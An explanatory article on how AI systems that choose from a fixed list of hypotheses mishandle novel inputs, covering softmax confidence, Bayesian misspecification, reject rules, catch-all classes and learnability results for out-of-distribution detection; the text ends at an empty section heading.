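# Closed hypothesis spaces in AI decision systems and the detection of novel inputs

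## How a system that picks from a fixed list goes wrong

Many AI systems decide by choosing from a fixed list. An image classifier picks an object type, a diagnostic program picks a disease, a household robot picks the goal that best explains a person's actions, and a language model answering a multiple-choice question picks a letter. Each entry is a *hypothesis*, one interpretation the system can assign to its input. The list is a *closed hypothesis space* when the system has to choose from it and treats it as if it contained the right answer. Often it does contain the right answer. For example, a system that reads handwritten digits needs only ten possible answers, as long as people give it only digits.

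A classifier trained only on photographs of elephants, hippos and lions has three possible outputs, so it labels a zebra as whichever of the three matches best. Nothing in the output shows that the correct answer was missing from the list. Ecologists face this problem when they use classifiers to sort pictures from automatic cameras. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, report that current wildlife classifiers label animals from outside their training data as species they do cover, and are overconfident in those labels. This includes SpeciesNet, which covers about 2,000 kinds of animal.

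A longer list helps, but in some fields it would have to be very long. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a program for judging the health of streams. Workers net insects, photograph them, and use a classifier to count the species, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or groups of species), and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy on those taxa only. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, the world has about 76,000, and the nets also bring up leaves and trash.

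### Novel inputs and ambiguous inputs

The zebra is a *novel input*, one for which no listed hypothesis is right. Novel inputs are easily confused with *ambiguous inputs*, which fit two or more listed hypotheses about equally well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes the two using a network that reads digits, for which a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous and a picture of clothing is novel.

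A reasonable system would be unsure in both cases, but they need different remedies. A sharper scan or a look at the neighbouring digits may settle what the scrawl is, because the right answer is already on the list. Evidence for 1 over 7 will not help with the clothing, which is not a digit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection" when a model declines to answer, and notes that extra training data does not resolve ambiguity where the classes themselves overlap.

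An ordinary input can still be novel to a system, as a zebra is to a classifier with no zebras on its list. *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (Vinokurov and Weinshall, 2016) makes this point about whole classes that are missing from the training data, sometimes because of how people collect labels. Observers who track birds can label behaviour only by day and when the birds are in sight, so whatever the birds do at night or out of view may be missing from the list, even though the instruments record it.

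An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the training data, but it isn't necessarily novel, because it may still belong to a known class. Huo and colleagues give the example of infrared night photographs shown to a classifier trained on daylight ones. The photographs look very different from the training data, but rejecting an infrared photograph of a lion is a mistake if lions are a known class.

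### Softmax and the missing question

Most classifiers end with a formula called *softmax*, which turns the network's raw score for each entry on the list into a probability. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. The probabilities therefore sum to one over the list, whatever the input. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) notes that this relies on the premise that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes.

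Suppose the elephant, hippo and lion classifier gives a photograph the raw scores 10, 5 and 5. The probability of "elephant" is

e^10 / (e^10 + e^5 + e^5) = 1 / (1 + e^−5 + e^−5) = 98.7%.

Now suppose another photograph gets 1, −4 and −4. Every score is nine points lower, which would usually mean that the network has found far less in the picture that looks like any of the three animals. The probability of "elephant" is

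e^1 / (e^1 + e^−4 + e^−4) = 1 / (1 + e^−5 + e^−5) = 98.7%.

The two expressions are identical once the top term cancels. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, the highest softmax probability depends only on how far the other scores fall below the top score, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The 98.7% therefore reflects which option fits best and by how much, but not the overall level of the scores, which bears on whether any option fits at all.

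The same cancellation affects ties.

| Raw scores (elephant, hippo, lion) | Softmax probabilities | A photograph that might produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% | a clear elephant |
| 1, −4, −4 | 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% | a zebra with a faintly elephantine outline |
| 8, 8, 1 | 50%, 50%, under 0.1% | a grey bulk in the dusk, elephant or hippo |
| −3, −3, −10 | 50%, 50%, under 0.1% | a wheelbarrow |

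These scores are invented, but Liu and colleagues report a real pair. Their classifier, which could choose from ten kinds of animal and vehicle, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a picture like those in its training data and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which fit none of its classes. The raw scores for the two pictures differed much more than these probabilities did.

### The same structure in four systems

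Image classifiers are the textbook case, but the division by a total over the list turns up elsewhere, sometimes without softmax.

A robot can use Bayesian reasoning to infer what a person wants. It starts with a probability for each candidate goal, multiplies each by how likely the person's action would be under that goal, and divides by the total over the candidates. Suppose a push on the robot's arm has likelihood 0.3 under one goal and 0.03 under each of two others. With equal starting probabilities, the leading goal ends at 83%. If the likelihoods are 0.0003 and 0.00003 instead, it still ends at 83%, even though the push is now a thousand times less likely under every goal. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person pushing a robot's arm to keep a cup close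 to the table, when the robot's model of what people care about leaves out distance to the table. They object that even methods that carefully track uncertainty over goals use the push only as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without considering that all of them may be wrong.

According to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), most object detectors deployed in self-driving cars work with a fixed set of object types, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and have no explicit mechanism for anything else. Detectors must also separate objects from background, so they can either give an unlisted object the wrong type or treat it as background. In experiments on *DriveOSS* (2026), a collection of 52 real driving scenes in weather from clear to snowy, unseen objects were still a major challenge for systems that label a car's surroundings in three dimensions.

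A language model answering a multiple-choice question is an unusual case, because the model has an enormous vocabulary and the short list comes from the person asking. A common way to grade such a test is to compare the scores the model gives A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and take the highest. This method ignores every other continuation, including an objection to the question, so some letter wins even if the experimenter has deleted the right option. A model that writes out a full reply has more room to object, unless the instructions demand a letter.

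*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes something close to the wheelbarrow row of the table. Language models scored candidate goals in planning puzzles, such as stacking lettered blocks, from a record of someone's moves. In one case the moves ruled out none of the 21 goals, and the model gave each the same score, 1/21, or about 4.8%. In another case the moves broke the puzzle's rules, and the model again spread its scores evenly. Anyone reading only the scores could not tell whether every goal was still possible or the moves made no sense.

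### The closed-world assumption

All four systems rely on what machine learning researchers call the *closed-world assumption*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The paper gives the example of a food classifier that violates this assumption when it receives a user's selfie and labels it as a dish.

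The phrase "closed world" came from logic and databases, where it has a different sense. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases* (published as a book chapter in 1978), defined it as a rule for answering questions, under which any fact that cannot be proved from the database is taken to be false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the answer is that the flight does not go there. Reiter noted that the rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain, so it cannot be used by someone who is unsure whether a given teacher teaches a given student.

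When the presumption fails, the two senses lead to opposite errors. An airline database that is missing a flight produces a false "no" when asked whether the flight exists, whereas a classifier with no zebra category produces a false "yes" by assigning the zebra to one of the categories it has. The closer precedent for the classifier's list is a separate premise that Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, called the domain closure assumption, which holds that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are.

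### Three designs

Most of the examples so far have used the plainest design, the *bare list*. Designers can also allow *abstention*, which lets the system decline to choose. The usual rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, is to accept the top answer only if its probability reaches some threshold. That works well for ambiguous inputs but less well for novel ones. A 90% threshold accepts both the scores 10, 5, 5 and the scores 1, −4, −4, because the underlying formula gives them the same probabilities. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) warns against confusing classification with a reject option, which still assumes that the truth is on the list, with *open-set recognition*. It reserves the second term for the harder task of sorting inputs into the known classes while rejecting those that belong to none.

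A second design adds a *catch-all option*, such as "other", "unknown" or "none of the above". In a classifier this is one more class with its own raw score, and its usefulness depends on what the designers trained it on. If the zebra scores 1, −4 and −4 on the three animals and "other" also scores −4, "elephant" still wins with 98.0%. If the network has learned to give "other" a 6 on pictures like this one, "other" wins with 99.3%. Geng and colleagues note that such a class is trained on labelled examples of things outside the list, so the designers must have thought of them, or at least collected them. A zebra may resemble none of those examples. A system can also have a catch-all option and use it badly. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 could label her an unknown object, but its software kept switching between that label, vehicle and bicycle, according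 to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

The remaining design is *open-ended generation*, where the system produces its own candidates. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that works this way, described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A person says something like "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and starts fetching oats and fruit. A language model then proposes dishes that would fit, perhaps fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait, and scores each against the person's words and actions. As the cooking goes on, the system drops dishes that no longer fit the evidence and adds new ones. If the scores are too uncertain, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person would like something warm or chilled.

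This removes the fixed list, but at any given moment the robot still assigns probabilities to only a handful of candidates. If the language model has not yet proposed the right dish, the robot is in the same position as the classifier with the zebra, except that its list can change at the next step.

### Two errors and one threshold

*Novelty detection* means deciding whether any listed hypothesis fits an input, rather than which fits best. The usual method gives each input a *novelty score*, a number for how unfamiliar it looks, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest such score is one minus the top softmax probability. A *false alarm* is a known input flagged as novel, and a *missed novelty* is a novel input accepted as one of the listed hypotheses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed novelties.

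For example, a system might give four known animals novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four novel animals scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. Flagging every score above 3.5 catches all the novel animals but raises one false alarm. Flagging only scores above 6.5 raises no false alarms but misses two novel animals. No threshold gets all eight right, because one known animal scores higher than two of the novel ones.

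Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs the detector catches against the share of known inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. In the example, the novel animal scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

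A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because a working system has to run at one threshold. Liu and colleagues tested softmax confidence on six collections of unfamiliar images and got an average AUROC of 90.9%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones.

How much a given error rate matters also depends on how common novel inputs are. In 2011, Dietterich roughly estimated that the insect classifier had an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the system flags a fifth of the insects from its 54 taxa as novel and accepts a fifth of the others. If a sample contains 100 insects from the listed taxa and 100 others, the system accepts 80 of the listed insects and 20 of the others, so a fifth of the insects it accepts are misclassified even if it never confuses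 two listed taxa. If the sample contains 900 others, the system accepts 180 of them along with the same 80 listed insects. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable without a solution to the problem of novel classes.

Softmax confidence can still help detect novel inputs. Pearce and colleagues observe that it gets an AUROC between 75% and 99% on common image benchmarks, while a score with no information about novelty should get 50%. They explain that a deep network learns to extract the features that tell its listed classes apart. An unfamiliar image usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so its raw scores tend to be closer together. For example, raw scores of 3, 2 and 2 give a top probability of only 58%. Softmax can therefore give a confident wrong answer on a novel input, but it doesn't always do so. Where it did fail in their experiments, the main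 cause was that the network had mapped unfamiliar images to the same region of its last layer as familiar ones. If two images are mapped to the same point there, no score computed from that layer can separate them.

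## What probability theory says when no listed hypothesis is true

A robot that infers a person's goal is using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new data arrive. For a list of n hypotheses and some data x, the probability of the first hypothesis becomes

P(h1 | x) = P(x | h1) P(h1) / [P(x | h1) P(h1) + … + P(x | hn) P(hn)].

P(h1) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(x | h1) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The result is the *posterior*. The sum in the denominator is the *evidence*, which measures how well the list as a whole predicted the data. Dividing by it removes any poor fit that all the hypotheses share, just as softmax gives the same output when every raw score drops by the same amount. The evidence cancels in the ratio of two posteriors, so the ratio depends only on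 the priors and likelihoods of those two hypotheses.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a system has two hypotheses about a coin, "heads 20%" and "heads 80%", and gives each a prior of 50%. The coin is fair, and a hundred tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails.

Each head is four times as likely under "80%" as under "20%", and the reverse is true for each tail. The 45 tails cancel 45 of the 55 heads, which leaves ten heads, so the odds in favour of "80%" are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to one. The posterior for "80%" is 99.9999%.

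Yet "80%" predicts the data very badly. A coin with that bias should give about 80 heads in 100 flips, with a standard deviation of 4, so 55 heads is 6.25 standard deviations too low. Such a coin would give 55 heads or fewer about once in 70 million runs of 100 flips. "20%" does even worse, because 55 heads is 8.75 standard deviations too high. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 in about 37% of runs.

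The arithmetic is correct. If the coin had come from a bag that held only 20% and 80% coins, a million to one would be the right odds, because one of those two coins must have produced this very unlikely run. The error is assuming that the bag held no other kinds of coin.

Any particular sequence of 100 tosses is improbable, so the size of the evidence is not enough to detect the error. The exact sequence of heads and tails had a probability of about 1.6 × 10^−37 under "80%", but even a fair coin gives it a probability of only 8 × 10^−31. To detect the misfit, one has to compare "80%" with a hypothesis from outside the list, as a catch-all option does, or compare the run with the runs that "80%" normally produces, as a predictive check does.

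### Where more data leads

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses matches the process that generated the data. Collecting more data reduces the influence of a badly chosen prior, but it generally does not help with misspecification, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

What more data does is push the posterior towards the least wrong entry. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Later work, including Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describes the destination as the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average,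 over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis. For a coin that really lands heads with probability p and a hypothesis of q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the only listed hypotheses are 80% and 20%. The coin's divergence is 0.159 from the 80% hypothesis and 0.297 from the 20% hypothesis, so 80% is closer. On average, each toss adds the difference, about 0.139, to the natural logarithm of the odds for 80% over 20%. After 1,000 tosses those odds are typically around 4^100, or 10^60 to one, although the 80% hypothesis is wrong by 25 percentage points.

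The fair coin is equally far (0.223) from both hypotheses. Berk noted that the carrier can contain more than one hypothesis, and that the posterior then need not converge. Here the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which drifts up and down at random. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it produces odds of 10^60 to one. Which hypothesis the odds favor is a matter of chance, and it will eventually change if the tosses continue. The system tends to become more certain over time even though neither hypothesis is better than the other.

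For a finite list and repeated independent observations, the law of large numbers is enough to show that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. This can fail when the list is infinite. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, constructs a problem in which a system must learn yes/no labels from an infinite list of classifiers. One classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are wrong nearly 36% of the time, and they make their mistakes only on a subset of "hard" examples, where they do no better than guessing. Because the list is infinite, some poor classifier will always have labelled every example in the sample correctly by luck. The Bayesian calculation assumes that a classifier's error rate is the same on every input, so it treats this perfect record as overwhelming evidence. The error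 rate of the Bayesian classifier stays near 36% however much data arrive. The data are sufficient to identify the good classifier, since another method, which minimises a mathematical bound on the error rate, does find it.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary curve fitting. In one simulation, about half of the data points had a random horizontal position and a height that was pure noise around zero. The rest sat exactly at the origin. The best curve is a flat line, which was on the list and was the closest entry in Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the models assumed equal noise everywhere, and the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly. In their experiments the problem got worse as the sample grew, with the posterior moving to ever more complex models. Standard Bayesian inference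 worked well once they removed the points at the origin, even though those look like the easiest points to fit. These results come from simulations rather than proofs, and they say that whether real data cause the same trouble needs further study.

The SafeBayes method remedies this by slowing the updating down. It raises each likelihood to a power called the *learning rate*, where 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating and 0 leaves the prior unchanged. It sets the rate by checking how well earlier data points predict later ones. In the curve-fitting example, the rate was about 0.4. Across the experiments, SafeBayes predicted much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

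Slower updating can help in the coin example. A system that keeps "20%" and "80%" at even odds predicts heads on the next toss with probability 50%, which is exactly right. Updating at full speed loses this prediction, because the 55 heads move the odds to a million to one in favor of "80%". With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds are only 4 to 1. But they still favor "80%", and the same odds could equally well come from having too little data about a coin that really does match one of the two hypotheses.

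Jewson recommends learning rates too, and several other repairs. Analysts can use distributions that allow for more extreme values, or replace the likelihood with a measure of fit that outliers distort less. They can also rerun the analysis with slightly different models and reconsider the model if the conclusions change a lot. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, adjust Bayesian intervals so that they stay reliable when the prior is wrong, but their repair does not cover a missing hypothesis because they assume that the model of the data is right. For a system with a short list, most of these methods make the choice among the entries more cautious or more stable, but do not test whether any entry is good enough.

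### Chow's rule for declining to answer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best rule for when a system should decline to choose. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for declining, where c is less than 0.5. If the top hypothesis has probability p, the average loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer only if p is greater than 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, p must exceed 0.8.

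Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that the threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the cost of declining to the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs $50 and sending the case to a person costs $5, the ratio is 0.1, and the system should answer when its top probability is above 90%. Chow proved that no other rule declines fewer inputs at the same error rate.

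He also derived a formula that calculates the error rate from the rate of declined inputs at different thresholds, without anyone checking the answers. This works because, if the probabilities are right, the system is wrong on 5% of the answers to which it assigns 95% probability. The formula is useful, but it depends on the probabilities being right and provides no way to test them.

That trust is misplaced with the coin. At a 90% threshold, the system declines only when the 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads, because 51 heads produce odds of 16 to one. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 8% of runs, so in the other 92% the system reports a bias the coin does not have. With 10,000 tosses it declines in only 0.8% of runs, so extra data make the rule worse at detecting an incomplete list.

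Chow assumed that all the classes were known, which, as Dalitz observes, leaves ambiguity as the only reason to decline to classify an input. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson proposed a separate "distance reject" for inputs that belong to no class, which declines an input that lies too far from all the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a model can support ambiguity rejection if it estimates only the probability of each class given the input. Novelty rejection also requires an estimate of how probable the input itself is, the quantity that Bayes' rule divides by.

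Chow's rule has a milder problem even when the list is complete, because real systems only estimate the probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule is then no longer optimal, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from aerial or satellite images of farmland near Feltwell, England, covering five types of land such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy across the range they studied, which went up to 20% of pixels declined. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they set and tested the thresholds on the same pixels, and a rule with more thresholds can fit those pixels more closely. Neither version is designed to handle an unlisted crop, and the system would decline a field of one only if it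 resembled two of the listed types about equally.

### Adding "something else" to the list

Adding a catch-all hypothesis can let the coin system reject everything on its original list. Suppose it adds "every sequence equally likely" with a prior of 1% and gives the other two hypotheses 49.5% each. The run with 55 heads is 4.8 million times as likely under the catch-all as under "80%". Multiplying by the ratio of the priors, 0.01/0.495, gives odds of about 97,000 to one for the catch-all, which raises its probability from 1% to 99.999%.

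This works so well partly through luck. A catch-all that treats every sequence as equally likely describes a fair coin, so whoever wrote it happened to add the true hypothesis to the list. With other coins, the result depends heavily on what the catch-all assumes. The table compares this version with one that assumes the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Both versions start with a probability of 1%.

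| Heads in 100 tosses | Shortfall from "heads 80%" | Posterior of "every sequence equally likely" | Posterior of "some fixed bias, all equally plausible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6.25 standard deviations | 99.999% | 99.995% |
| 65 | 3.75 standard deviations | 8.5% | 51% |
| 75 | 1.25 standard deviations | under 0.001% | 0.5% |

In the middle row, 65 heads is a very poor match for "80%", and a coin with a 65% bias is the natural explanation. But the first catch-all predicts about 50 heads, so it also fits badly, and "80%" keeps a posterior of more than 91%. The second catch-all reaches about even odds. The data and the prior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how an unknown coin behaves.

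Dalitz argues that a designer cannot simply add an "unknown" class to a classifier because nobody knows how its members are distributed, and the training data for the known classes cannot supply the answer. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage had argued about the same point decades earlier, in an exchange published in 1962 and excerpted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on the Error Statistics blog. They discussed whether anyone can list all possible hypotheses. Savage agreed that being tied to an over-rigid list is dangerous, but thought that a "something else" entry would complete it. He considered this workable as long as one could honestly believe that "something else" was rather improbable. When it is probable, the vague guess about its likelihood dominates the calculation.

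### An antenna monitor with an "unknown" state

Padhraic Smyth, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had to make such a guess in the early 1990s. He was building software to detect faults in the machinery that points the laboratory's large ground antennas, which communicate with spacecraft. Smyth explains in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that thousands of different faults could occur. Each is very unlikely, but some will happen over time, and modeling them all is impractical.

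The software summarised the sensor readings every four seconds. A neural network trained on simulated faults then divided its probability among normal operation and three common faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short-circuited amplifier. Smyth added a fifth state for everything else. Its probability came from Bayes' rule:

P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)].

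He estimated p(x | known), the density of readings under the known conditions, from the training data. For simplicity, and because density estimates need far more data as the number of measurements grows, he used only the two most sensitive of his 12 measurements. For the unknown state he assumed a flat density, with every reading within certain bounds equally likely. He called choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". He also had to assume how often unknown faults occur and how long they last, and chose one every 20 minutes, lasting ten seconds on average.

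Smyth tested the monitor on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, introducing known faults 15 and 45 minutes into the test. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, while the antenna was supposedly working normally, the monitor reported the unknown state. The sensor records showed large, unplanned disturbances during that period. A version without the unknown state also detected a problem but labelled it as one of the three known faults. In further tests, Smyth left some known faults out of the training data. When he later presented these faults, the monitor assigned them to the unknown state every time. He does not say how many such tests he ran. Engineers already knew about the omitted faults, so the results cannot show how the monitor would handle a fault that barely changed the two measurements it used.

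With a flat density, the fifth state amounts to a threshold, so the monitor favours "unknown" whenever the reading's density under the known conditions falls below a constant. The designer's bounds help to set that constant. If a measurement could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the flat density is 0.01. If the designer allows values up to 10,000, it falls to 0.0001, and a reading's density under the known conditions must be a hundred times lower before the monitor flags it. Smyth recognised this and saw his assumed density as a way of setting the threshold automatically. He and his colleague Jeff Mellstrom also showed, in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems* (1993), that such a monitor can work without any examples of faults.

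Researchers still use the assumption that novel inputs are spread uniformly. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, ranking inputs by their density under the known data gives the best possible AUROC. But whether inputs are spread uniformly depends on how one measures them. Cars whose speeds are spread evenly between 20 and 100 kilometres an hour do not have evenly spread journey times over the same distance, so a detector based on speed and one based on journey time rely on different assumptions about novel inputs.

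### Philosophers on the catch-all

Philosophers of science met the same problem when they used Bayes' rule to describe how scientists judge theories. Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* that finding a theory's probability with the rule requires the probability of the observations if the theory is false. But a theory can be false in many ways, including ways nobody has thought of, and each would lead to different observations. Salmon proposes comparing theories only with their rivals instead of judging them one at a time. Applied to the coin, this keeps the million-to-one odds favoring "80%" over "20%" but drops the claim that "80%" is almost certainly true. This position is defensible, but a system that has to act on its answer needs to know whether either hypothesis is any good.

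Abner Shimony's 1970 essay "Scientific Inference" keeps a place for hypotheses that nobody has yet proposed, as part of a view of scientific reasoning he called tempered personalism. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, Shimony conceded that his general arguments for the view had weaknesses that Teller had found, but he did not abandon it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose a version they call open-minded Bayesianism. It requires a catch-all hypothesis, but describes it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, the old catch-all splits into that theory and a smaller catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes the same step for a newly discovered disease. If "some unknown disease" had a probability of 5%, for example, the new disease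 might take 2% and leave 3% for the catch-all, and the probabilities of the diseases already listed would not change. A set of assignments describes ignorance more accurately than a single number, but gives a less definite answer. If the set contained both of the catch-alls in the table, 65 heads would put the probability of "something else" anywhere between 8.5% and 51%.

Savage's condition that "something else" should be improbable is also open to doubt. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence as well as the theory they accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. For example, nineteenth-century theorists of heredity did not consider the kinds of explanation that later replaced their own. If such failures are normal in science, a catch-all prior of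 1% is far too low. One reply is that today's much larger research communities explore the alternatives more thoroughly than a few Victorian naturalists could.

For a classifier in use, the prior is usually easier to settle than the likelihood. The ecologists who sort stream insects can examine a few nets by hand and count the specimens that fall outside their 54 taxa, which gives them a reasonable estimate of how common novel inputs are. They learn much less from this about what the next unlisted species will look like.

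### Testing a hypothesis without a rival

A *predictive check* tests whether a hypothesis fits the data without comparing it to an alternative. The analyst chooses a summary of the data, such as the number of heads, and calculates or simulates the values the hypothesis predicts. If the real value lies far outside the predicted range, the hypothesis fails. For "heads 80%", nearly all simulated runs of 100 tosses give between 68 and 92 heads, so the hypothesis fails if the real run has 55. The same check can test the whole list at once. If each simulated run starts by picking "20%" or "80%" at random, the results cluster around 20 and 80 heads. The real run falls between the clusters, so the list fails too.

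A check of this kind can miss a false hypothesis if it uses the wrong summary of the data. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. It gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, so "fair coin" passes a check on the number of heads. The hypothesis fails a check on the number of switches between heads and tails, because the alternating coin makes 99 and a fair coin should make about 50. Analysts also have to avoid checking a hypothesis against a feature they used to fit it. If they estimate a coin's probability of heads from 55 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate will be 55%, and a check on the number of heads is bound to pass.

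With enough data, a check can also reject a hypothesis that is good enough for practical purposes. If a coin lands heads 80.1% of the time, the hypothesis of 80% will fail a check by about eight standard deviations after ten million tosses. Someone betting on the next toss would lose almost nothing by using 80%. A failed check therefore shows that a hypothesis is wrong, but the analyst still has to judge whether the error matters.

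Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as, loosely, a predictive check. Bayesians who believe their model expect the posterior to settle down quickly, and SafeBayes chooses a learning rate well below 1 only when it doesn't. A low learning rate may therefore be a warning that the list of hypotheses is wrong, as well as a way to limit the damage.

A prediction about the coin is easy to check because 100 tosses give the analyst plenty to compare it with. An image classifier often has only one photograph. Checking whether that photograph is typical of elephants, hippos or lions requires a model of what photographs of each animal look like, which standard neural network classifiers do not contain. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the distribution of inputs is especially hard to estimate when each input has many features, because this takes extremely large training sets or strong assumptions.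 A photograph has at least as many features as pixels. The check is easier for a robot that infers a person's goal from their movements, because it already has a formula for how likely each movement is under each goal.

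## Proofs about when novelty can be detected

Designers have examples of the known classes but usually none of the novel inputs, so a detector must learn to separate the two using only the known examples. Some theorems show when no method can do this, and others guarantee a limited kind of success under stated conditions.

### What it means for novelty detection to be learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that, once in use, receives a mixture of known inputs from one source and novel ("out-of-distribution") inputs from another. A learning method trains on n labelled examples from the known source and none from the novel source. It then produces a rule that assigns each input to a known class or flags it as novel. In the simplest case, the rule's error is the share of inputs it gets wrong.

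A situation here consists of a known source, a novel source and the share of inputs that are novel. Novelty detection is *learnable*, for a given family of rules and a given set of situations, if the gap between one method's average error and the error of the best rule in the family shrinks towards zero in every situation as the number of examples, n, grows. The same limit on the gap at each n must also hold in every situation. If the limit at 10,000 examples is one percentage point, the gap must be no larger than that in any situation.

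The standard is relative, so if the best rule in the family is wrong on 30% of inputs, a method that ends up wrong on 30% has succeeded. This is hard because the method must cope with every novel source in the set without having trained on any of them. Ordinary classification theory doesn't need to limit the possible sources to a set, because training and test inputs come from the same source.

### Why overlap defeats every method

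Suppose some unlisted insects look exactly like some listed ones in photographs. These lookalikes include 20% of the listed insects and 50% of the unlisted ones. The rule handles all other insects correctly, but it must either accept the lookalikes or flag them.

Accepting the lookalikes misclassifies half of the unlisted insects, and flagging them misclassifies a fifth of the listed ones. If 10% of the insects in a net are unlisted, accepting the lookalikes gives an error of 5% and flagging them gives 18%. If 80% are unlisted, accepting them gives 40% and flagging them gives 4%. The best rule depends on how common unlisted insects are, which can't be learned from the training photographs because they show only listed insects. However many of these photographs it has, a method that accepts the lookalikes does 36 points worse than the best rule when 80% of the insects are unlisted, and a method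 that flags them does 13 points worse when 10% are.

Fang and colleagues prove in general that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible error on the mixture equals the weighted average of the lowest possible errors on known inputs alone and on novel inputs alone. With one known class, both of those separate errors are zero, because a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs and a rule that flags everything makes none on novel inputs. The lowest possible error on the mixture would then also have to be zero, which is impossible if the sources overlap. Therefore, if the set of situations includes every possible pair of sources, detection is unlearnable for any family of rules that offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into known and novel. A similar theorem holds for the AUROC, which does not depend on the share of novel inputs. In that case, detection is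 unlearnable because two novel sources can overlap different parts of the known source, so the best ranking for one is not the best for the other.

### Novel inputs in the gaps

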